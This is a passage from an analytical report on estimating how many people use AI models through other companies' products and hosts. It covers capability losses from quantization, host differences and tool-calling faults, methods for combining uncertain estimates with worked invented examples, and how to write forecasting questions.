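An agent can make more errors without its final score changing much. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested quantized models on simulated customer-service tasks, and their scores barely changed. But in the comparison it highlights, the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent could usually try again. A product that stops after two failed calls could fail tasks that the test counts as solved.

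### Shorter context and shorter answers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. Hosts can set a lower limit than the model supports. Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same open model offered identical context windows in only about 44% of cases.

A lower context limit affects only requests that exceed it, but those may fail completely. Suppose a host accepts up to 32,000 tokens per request and 15% of its customers' requests are longer. If those all fail and the rest work normally, retention is 0.85, but a test of short questions would give 1.

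Products fill part of the model's context window with their own instructions and tools. Willison (2025) cited an estimate that the instructions in coding tools such as Cursor took up about 24,000 of Claude 4's 200,000 tokens. Connecting the tool to GitHub through a popular add-on took another 55,000. That left 121,000, or about 60%, for the programmer's code and the conversation.

Limits on answer length mostly affect hard problems. The 16-bit model in the quantization example used about 12,700 tokens per AIME problem but 1,900 per GSM8K problem. A host that stopped every answer at 8,000 tokens would probably ruin many of the model's AIME answers but almost none of its GSM8K answers. Cutting back a model's reasoning can have a similar effect, which may be why Gemini did badly on medical questions in the audit of shadow APIs.

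### Faulty tool-calling

To use a tool, a model has to write a request in an exact format, and the host's software has to recognise it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case where this often failed. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM with a standard set of 4,000 requests and got 218 valid tool calls, 17% of the 1,286 the model made through Moonshot's own API on the same requests.

The engineer found three faults in vLLM and none in the model's weights. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also converted empty messages into a form that added stray characters to the prompt. Its parser, the code that reads the model's output, discarded calls whose labels didn't follow Moonshot's exact format. Moonshot's API avoids this last problem by correcting the labels in earlier messages before the model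 sees them.

After the fixes, the final table shows 1,007 valid calls, or 78% of the official number (the text gives 971). This slightly overstates the agreement with the official API, because about 18% of the calls the model attempted were in cases where the official API had made none. Another 318 calls were invalid, some because the model tried to use tools it hadn't been offered. Moonshot's API prevents this with software called the Enforcer, which lets the model name only available tools.

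### Cheaper models and blocked abilities

When a product sends some requests to a cheaper model, the frontier model's served share should reflect the resulting loss. Suppose a frontier model scores 80% on a test where guessing scores zero, a cheaper model scores 50%, and the product sends a random 30% of its requests to the cheaper model. The product scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, or 0.89 of the frontier model's score. The frontier model's served share is 0.7 and its retention is 1, so its contribution is 0.7 of the product's use. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.89 would count the loss from using the cheaper model twice.

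How much capability users actually lose depends on which requests the product sends to a cheap model. They may lose nothing if it sends only simple questions there, but a hard question may go unanswered. *compar:IA* notes that a closed API may also use routing or tools that users can't see.

A developer may also limit some abilities, such as finding security flaws, to approved customers. For everyone else, measured retention then depends on which version of the model the wrapper is compared with. A wrapper may retain everything relative to the public API, which also blocks the ability, but nothing on that task relative to the unrestricted model. Comparing it with the unrestricted model is more useful for estimating who has access to a dangerous ability.

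### What products add

A product can also make a model more useful. It may search the customer's documents and add relevant passages to the question, which is called retrieval. It may give the model tools, or use software called scaffolding that lets the model work in steps and check its results. The product's owner may train the model further on one kind of task.

The Enforcer provides such a gain by preventing a type of mistake the model otherwise makes. In the customer-service tests, a scaffold that let agents retry failed calls offset most of the loss from quantization. Even a small change to how a model generates text can help. In the quantization example, adding a penalty during generation made the 16-bit model's answers about 10% shorter and raised its average score from 63.5% to 66.7%, though the uncertainty on that 3.2-point gain was 1.9 points.

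Retrieval can make the formula useless. If the contract-drafting app answers questions about a law firm's own contracts, a reference model without those documents can only guess, so any success by the app would give an enormous or undefined retention. Giving the reference model the same documents solves this. Retention then measures how much of the model's own ability the app preserves, and a separate comparison without the documents measures how much the app adds. Specialised training needs no such adjustment, because the reference model can attempt the same tasks and a retention above one is meaningful.

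### The same model on different hosts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ran GPT-OSS 120B on 11 hosts in August 2025. Each host answered the 30 questions of AIME 2025 in 32 separate runs, and Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, lists the median scores:

| Host | Score by 15 August | Retention relative to the top hosts | Score on 20 August |
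|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 1.00 | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 0.96 | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 0.93 | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 0.89 | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 0.86 | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | 0.39 | Not listed |

Azure's loss came from its serving software, not the weights. Azure ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium instead of high. Azure fixed this within days. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score, although the company claimed in a press release that they keep their original accuracy.

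The same host can lose more of a model's capability on some tests than on others. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that Amazon's version was 10% behind the leading host on AIME, 6.3 points behind on GPQA and 4.9% behind on a test of following instructions. A different host led each test. The leader on any one test was probably a little lucky, so using it as the reference slightly exaggerates the other hosts' losses.

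*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of differences between hosts. It uses request logs, price lists and measurements for October to December 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to open models hosted by other companies. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1.

Hosts mostly priced popular models within 5% of the developer's price, but their service varied much more. Some responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests and others to almost 5%. Some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer, which an app could easily mistake for a real one. Choosing hosts by their measured performance made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90% faster on average than using DeepSeek's own service.

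Li and colleagues didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good, so their study can't provide a retention figure. Several of them work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ. Still, their finding that context limits and errors vary between hosts is a good reason not to assume that every copy of a model has a retention of one.

### Developers' tests of other hosts

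Moonshot checks how well other companies run its models. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it said that Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes Moonshot's test, which sends a host the same requests Moonshot has already run on its own API. The test then compares when the model calls a tool on each service and what the call contains. The engineer who debugged vLLM used this test.

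Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. This version first checks that a host applies the right settings, then tests reading text in images, visual reasoning, competition maths, tool-calling and software engineering. The official API scored 91.0 on reading text in images, 78.8 on visual reasoning and 98.4 on AIME 2025, the competition maths test. Moonshot allows up to 98,304 tokens per AIME answer because long answers reveal quantization damage and memory faults that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

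Moonshot says that wrong generation settings caused many of the poor scores customers had complained about, and that differences between its own API and other hosts were "widespread". It promises a public leaderboard, but the announcement doesn't include any host's score. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has an interest in finding fault with them. Most of the test is public, so a host or an independent researcher can repeat it.

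OpenAI includes a compatibility test with its GPT-OSS models. Its maths component asks the 30 AIME questions eight times each, according to Willison (2025).

### Designing a sound test

A fair comparison runs the same tasks on the deployed version and the developer's official API, with the same settings and at about the same time. Otherwise a change in either service could look like a loss of capability. If the developer doesn't offer an API, a careful run of the published weights can be the reference.

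Repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 30 questions right, the standard error of a single run is about 5.5 points. Averaging 32 runs reduces it to about 1 point. More runs don't make the 30 questions more representative, so a test of general capability needs more questions too.

Scoring rules can even change which version looks better. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 tasks where tools temporarily failed. These are the results for one of five prompts:

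| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Each version scored on the tasks it could complete without faults | 4-bit ahead by 17.5 points |
| Both versions scored on the same such tasks | No difference |
| All tasks, with lenient reading of the output | 8-bit ahead by 28.3 points |
| All tasks, with strict reading of the output | 4-bit ahead by 15.0 points |

The 8-bit version broke the output format much more often, so its lead depended on software that accepted misformatted output. The best way to estimate what users get is to count all tasks and read the output as the product's own software does.

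Testing through the product itself is better where possible, because the result then includes the effects of hidden instructions, shortened context, routing and tools. Measuring each effect separately and multiplying the results can go wrong, because a good scaffold may correct errors that count in full when the model is tested without it.

Product tests are harder to run because the tester may have to type questions by hand and the product may remember earlier ones. As with fingerprinting, the tasks should resemble what the product's users ask, and a refusal of a normal request should count as a failure. If the reference scores 80% and the product 70%, the tester needs about 290 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 30 questions would usually miss it.

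### How far behind the frontier is typical use?

Products can also lag because they stay on older models. In January 2025, the median OpenRouter token came from a model that scored 0.30 on Demirer and colleagues' index of test results. At the end of the year, that score was 0.44, while the best model scored above 0.7.

The median token probably lagged the best model by about a year. The best models before OpenAI's o1 scored slightly more than GPT-4's 0.24. In late 2024, o1 raised the top score by about 0.16, as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. This put the top score somewhat above 0.40, close to the median token's score a year later. The ratio of 0.44 to 0.7 shouldn't be read as the share of capability retained, because equal steps on the index don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability.

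The gap also depends on the task. In late 2025, the average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Programmers moved to each new Claude model almost immediately, while the most popular model for trivia and marketing was still an older one. Much of this is deliberate, since a cheap model may translate well enough. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February. An OpenRouter analyst said open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

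Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that use of new models on OpenRouter rose rapidly and levelled off within weeks. But use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after Claude 4 Sonnet came out. Li and colleagues found that AI Ping's customers also still used Qwen2.5-72B despite newer Qwen releases, and suggest that companies keep a model once they have tested it and tuned their prompts for it.

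The lag is probably longer outside OpenRouter, because OpenRouter's customers switch models unusually readily. A product that still runs last year's model has a served share of zero for the new one, however well it runs the old one. The top model in the index has also been changing more often, so a company that takes six months to test each new model may never offer the best one available.

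## How are partial measures combined, and how reliable is the result?

An estimate of how many people a model reaches through other companies usually has to combine a user count from one of them, a fingerprinting result for another and a rough guess about many more. A careful estimate can often distinguish one million people from ten million, but usually not ten million from fifteen million.

### The procedure

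1. Decide which version of the model, which month and which region the estimate covers, and whether it measures reach or capability-weighted use.
2. List every channel, including those with no data. Leaving one out amounts to estimating it at zero.
3. Choose a measure for each channel, and count each request at only one point on its path.
4. For reach, remove the overlap between channels.
5. Attach a range to every input and work out the range of the total.
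6. Compare the total with a figure that played no part in the estimate, such as revenue or a disclosed user count.

The choice of quantity can change the conclusion. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026. Concentration among model developers rises by 72% when weighted by customer spending, but token counts don't show the market consolidating.

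### A worked example for a closed model

Juniper 2 is an invented closed model. A researcher wants to know how many people worldwide it reached in October 2026 through companies other than its developer.

| Channel | Calculation | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large wrappers | 20 million users × 0.5 | 10 million | 6.6 to 15 million |
| Small wrappers | 2,000 products × 3,000 users × 0.5 | 3 million | 0.8 to 12 million |
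| Companies' internal assistants | 4,000 companies × 500 staff | 2 million | 1 to 4 million |
| Total before removing overlap | | 15 million | 11 to 25 million |

The large wrappers publish their user numbers. The researcher estimates the number of small wrappers by capture-recapture, and their average audience from a sample of app-store listings. The last row comes from a survey of business customers. The 0.5 is the share of users who got at least one answer from Juniper 2 that month, which differs from the served share of requests.

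The total's range is narrower than the 8 to 31 million we get by adding the three lowest values together and the three highest values together, because the three estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high.

Some people appear in this total more than once. Suppose a survey finds that people who use Juniper 2 through other companies' products use an average of 1.25 such products. Downstream reach is then 15 million ÷ 1.25 = 12 million people. If the 1.25 is itself uncertain by a factor of 1.2, the range is about 8 to 21 million.

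In the same survey, 40% of these people also use the developer's own app, so about 7 million use Juniper 2 only through other companies. Adding the 30 million users the developer reports for the model in its app gives a total reach of about 37 million. The range is only about 35 to 43 million because most of the total comes from a direct count. The figure for total reach can therefore be precise even when the estimate of downstream use is very poor.

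### How errors combine

The small wrappers have the widest range in the table because their estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers. The number of products is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, which here means that the true number has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate times 1.5. The average audience is uncertain by a factor of 3, and the share of users who got Juniper 2 by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

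**combined factor = e^√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²) = e^1.36 ≈ 3.9**

If the errors are all in the same direction, the combined factor can be as high as 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9, and the range for small wrappers would be 0.3 to 27 million instead of 0.8 to 12 million.

Errors are often correlated when several inputs come from the same search. An app-store search for "Juniper" tends to find popular products that use the model heavily, so both the average audience and the share may be too high. The search also misses obscure products, so the number of wrappers is too low, which partly offsets the high average.

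Small wrappers account for a fifth of the total but about 60% of its variance. Most of that variance comes from uncertainty about their average audience, so this is the input most worth measuring better. Narrowing its uncertainty from a factor of 3 to 1.5 would lower the top of the total's range from 25 million to about 22 million. A perfect count of the small wrappers would hardly change that upper figure. The next most valuable input is the share of the large wrappers' users who got Juniper 2. A researcher with little time might start there, because it requires testing three products rather than sampling a hundred.

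### Checking use against revenue

Revenue is a better check on use than on reach, because developers charge for tokens rather than people. Here is Juniper 2's downstream use in the same month, in trillions of tokens, assuming that requests are equally long whichever model answers them:

| Channel | All use | Served share | Retention | Capability-weighted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wrappers | 60 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 21.6 |
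| Small wrappers | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Internal assistants | 15 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| Total | 85 | | | 39.1 |

The token total before adjusting for retention is the right one to compare with revenue, because customers pay for tokens whether or not the deployed version works well. Juniper 2 processed 24 + 5 + 13.5 = 42.5 trillion tokens.

Suppose the developer reports that these customers paid $45 million for the model that month. Checking the estimate against that figure requires a token price, and a price three months out of date could make a good estimate look bad. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index of token prices that stood above $2 per million in June 2026 and at 99 cents on 5 September. At 99 cents, $45 million buys about 45 trillion tokens, which agrees well with the estimate. At $2, it buys 22.5 trillion, and the estimate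 would look almost twice as high as it should be.

Prices also vary between customers of the same model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a team of three people whose coding agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. The $1.3 million bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens, but the team's leader said turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000, or 50 cents per million. OpenAI employs him and covered the cost, so these tokens presumably brought in no customer revenue.

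The case also shows why revenue can't confirm a user count. If someone chatting with a model uses 200,000 tokens a week, as assumed earlier, 603 billion tokens would be a month's use for about 700,000 people.

For real companies, the revenue figure is often uncertain too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* puts OpenAI's total annual recurring revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025 but notes that the API's share is unclear. Nagle and Yue assume 20%, based on industry reports. If the true share were 40%, any estimate of token use based on API revenue would double.

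When the combined estimate disagrees with the figure implied by revenue, it's better to look for the cause than to average the two. An estimate far below the revenue-based figure may leave out a channel. If the researcher already used revenue to estimate one of the channels, agreement between the two figures is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

### An open-weight model

The procedure is the same for an open-weight model, but the channels differ. Suppose Birch, an invented model with 400 billion parameters, has 3 million downloads.

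| Channel | Estimate | Uncertain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrappers that use hosted copies | 4 million people | 2 |
| A code editor's heavily retrained derivative | 0.5 million | 1.3 |
| Private deployments (300 companies × 2,500 active staff) | 0.75 million | 3 |
| People who run it themselves | 0.02 million | 5 |

The total is about 5.3 million, with a range of roughly 3 to 10 million before removing overlap. The calculation doesn't use the 3 million downloads. They might help estimate the last row, but even a fivefold error in that row would change the total by less than 2%. That row could be the largest for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

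As with Composer 2, the derivative's users belong on a separate line.

### Can public data show how widely people use a model?

Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, GitHub stars, search volume, social media mentions, citations, forum threads and news coverage as too disconnected from use. A regulator needs to know when a particular model passes a threshold, when it falls below it again, and how many of its users are in the EU, and none of these figures shows that. Some don't exist for closed models, and others are easy to fake.

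They also reject surveys. Most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version, so a survey could at best estimate the users of a product or a family of models. It would also need a large, representative sample every month or so, which would be expensive.

Lambert and Brand are more optimistic because they find that their other usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. However, they give no correlation figure, and their own data partly support and partly contradict the claim.

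Downloads are least reliable for showing how much a model is used. In May 2026, months after its use surged on OpenRouter, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash wasn't among the ten most downloaded models in its size class, even though the tenth had only 3.8 million downloads. Llama 3.1 405B was second in that class with 20.6 million, long after Meta's models had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter.

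Three very different measures agree much more closely on countries' shares. Lambert and Brand's totals imply that Chinese models received about 62% of new downloads between March 2025 and March 2026. Chinese models also had 72.7% of the top-ten tokens in January 2026 and 70% of new derivatives in February.

The agreement does not hold for individual developers. In February 2026 Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major developers combined, but DeepSeek led in tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had OpenRouter's full records, count 14.37 trillion tokens for DeepSeek in the year to November 2025, roughly half of all open-model tokens if open models had about 27% of 100 trillion. Even two measures from the same website can rank models very differently. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes on Hugging Face,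 where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Likes don't measure use, so this doesn't refute Lambert and Brand, but it is a reason not to rely on any one popularity ranking.

Trends in different measures show the same broad shift from American to Chinese models, but they can still mislead about a single model family. Llama's total downloads grew by almost half in the six months to March 2026, even though Meta had already dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. A cumulative total can't show a decline in use, which a regulator needs to see.

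Dates are uncertain too. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became the leading base for new derivatives as early as June 2024, but they attribute an outlier that month mostly to spam, and Meta's share didn't peak until August.

Lambert and Brand are right about the general direction of the market, and Röttger and colleagues are right that downloads can't show when one model crosses a threshold. But outsiders can sometimes tell which side of a threshold a model is on, so Röttger and colleagues go too far if they mean that this is never possible. Juniper 2's estimated downstream reach of 8 to 21 million is clearly above 5 million. It could be above or below 10 million, and an estimate for the EU alone would have a wider range. Since outsiders can settle the easy cases, a regulator could demand company data only for models near the threshold.

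Röttger and colleagues also undervalue surveys. Researchers can ask people which products they use without asking which model is inside, and the answers would provide the overlap figure missing from the company reports that Röttger and colleagues propose. Overlap probably changes slowly enough for one survey a year to be useful.

### When several measures share a bias

Agreement between measures is reassuring only if their errors have different causes. Downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter tokens mostly reflect the choices of software developers. If developers like a model, all three may rise together, even if few ordinary people use a product that runs it. All three would also miss most use of a model that banks run on their own servers.

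Some measures are linked even more directly. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually has to download it first, so more fine-tuning raises both the download count and the fine-tune count.

Suppose two measures are each uncertain by a factor of 2. If their errors are independent, their average (on a logarithmic scale) is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.8. If the two measures share exactly the same error, the factor stays at 2, and adding eight more such measures wouldn't help. Adding one measure with a different weakness, such as a survey of office workers or a company's revenue, would be better.

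### The measures compared

| Measure | What it counts | Usual error | Models covered | Ease of manipulation | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company user reports | Accounts or IP addresses | Too high if people use several products; too low for API customers | Both | Hard to check from outside | Reach of large products |
| Revenue | Sales | Misses free use; price often unknown | Mostly closed | Hard if audited | Checking total use |
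| Marketplace tokens | Tokens through one aggregator | Far too low as a total | Both | Moderate, through free offers | A minimum for use; quick changes |
| Business spending data | Paying firms or dollars | Often misses cloud and wrapper purchases | Mostly closed | Hard | Size of intermediaries |
| Surveys of individuals | People who report using a product | Can't identify the model | Both | Hard | Overlap between products |
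| Public code and packages | Projects that mention a model or developer | Too high for actual use; misses private code | Both | Easy | Finding possible wrappers |
| App stores | Products and installations | Includes unused apps; misses web products | Mostly closed | Moderate | Audience of consumer wrappers |
| Subprocessor lists | Named suppliers | Misses models bought through clouds | Mostly closed | Hard | Finding business wrappers |
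| Outage tests | Products that fail with a model | Too low, because of backups | Mostly closed | Hard | Finding dependence |
| Internet scans | Visible servers | Too low, because of firewalls | Open | Easy, with decoys | Evidence of self-hosting |
| Downloads | Requests for files | Too high for small models; too low for hosted large ones | Open | Very easy | Broad trends |
| Family trees | Public derivatives | Too low, because of missing tags and private copies | Open | Easy, with spam | Linking copies to a base model |
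| Fingerprinting | Which model answers test questions | Can miss routed or unknown models | Both | Moderate | Shares in large products |
| Capability tests | Scores on chosen tasks | Either direction | Both | Moderate | Retention |

A measure marked "Both" can work for closed and open-weight models, though not necessarily equally well. A subprocessor list is hard to manipulate because a false one could get the vendor into legal trouble, whereas anyone can add thousands of downloads with a short script.

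### Calibrating a measure on a known case

If a developer discloses how much its model is used, a researcher can divide that figure by a public measure to get a multiplier. For example, if a model processed 200 trillion tokens in a month and OpenRouter handled 1 trillion of them, the multiplier is 200. A researcher could apply the same multiplier to a model whose developer discloses nothing, but it may not be accurate for that model.

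Nagle and Yue calibrated OpenRouter against the rest of the market in three ways:

| Compared with | OpenRouter's share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Google's disclosed token count, May–June 2025 | 0.43% | about 230 |
| OpenAI's estimated API revenue, May–June 2025 | 0.30% | about 330 |
| Menlo Ventures' market estimate, first half of 2025 | 1.06% | about 94 |

The multipliers differ by a factor of 3.5, partly because they measure different things. The first is a ratio of tokens for one company, the second is a ratio of dollars for another, and the third covers the whole market. Google's count may include tokens from its own products as well as its API.

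Nagle and Yue treat Menlo's $8.4 billion figure as spending in the first six months of 2025, but the wording in Demirer and colleagues suggests it is a yearly rate. If it is a yearly rate, OpenRouter's $182 million a year would be about 2% of the market. Using Nagle and Yue's estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole of 2025, OpenRouter's share would be 0.5%. That estimate assumes exponential growth in the second half of the year, and a straight line through the same data would give $21.2 billion.

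Anthropic's sales can be used to test whether one company's multiplier works for another. In the week of 14 September 2025, OpenRouter's customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models, according to Nagle and Yue's calculation from list prices. Applying OpenAI's multiplier gives about $900 million a week, or $47 billion a year. But Anthropic earned only about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by usage in 2025, according to its IPO prospectus. Sales were growing, so September was probably above the year's average, but that can't explain a twelvefold difference. Anthropic's multiplier was probably closer to 30 than 330, because its models were so much more popular on OpenRouter than OpenAI's.

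Multipliers also change over time. Trišović and colleagues found that 0.03% of scientific papers used or customised a foundation model in 2015, while another 0.12% only cited one, so there were five citing papers for every one that used a model. By 2024 the shares were 1.4% and 1.8%, or about 2.3 citing papers for every one that used a model. Applying the 2015 ratio to the 2024 citations would have put use at 0.64% of papers, less than half the actual 1.4%.

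A researcher should therefore calibrate on more than one model with similar customers and prices in the same months. The spread between their multipliers gives a rough range. With only OpenAI's multiplier of 330 and Anthropic's of 30, the middle estimate for a third company would be about 100, uncertain by a factor of at least 3.3.

### Writing a forecasting question

A forecasting question needs an answer that people who disagree about AI can agree on later. This is a poor one:

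> Will most people who use Claude in 2026 do so through other companies' products?

Nobody publishes the answer. The question also doesn't specify which Claude models count, how often someone has to use one, or how to treat people who use both Anthropic's app and a wrapper, so two careful researchers could reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

This version is much better:

> Will Anthropic's annual report for 2026, as first filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, show that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up at least 50% of its 2026 revenue? If the report gives only dollar amounts, the share is their unrounded ratio. The question is void if Anthropic has not filed a report with this information by 30 June 2027.

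The question specifies a document, a threshold and a deadline, and the void rule applies if Anthropic never publishes the figure. The share was 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, so the answer isn't obvious. A forecaster would also find it difficult to influence the outcome.

But the better question is about revenue rather than users. Anyone who uses the forecast to estimate reach still has to estimate how revenue relates to the number of users, and give a range for that estimate too.

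A forecasting question about downloads or tokens should also specify which versions of the model count and whether derivatives and free requests do. It should name the archived copy of the page that decides the answer, because websites change their counting methods and sometimes revise old totals. Questions with money at stake should avoid download thresholds, because someone with a bet on the outcome could inflate the count past the threshold in an evening.
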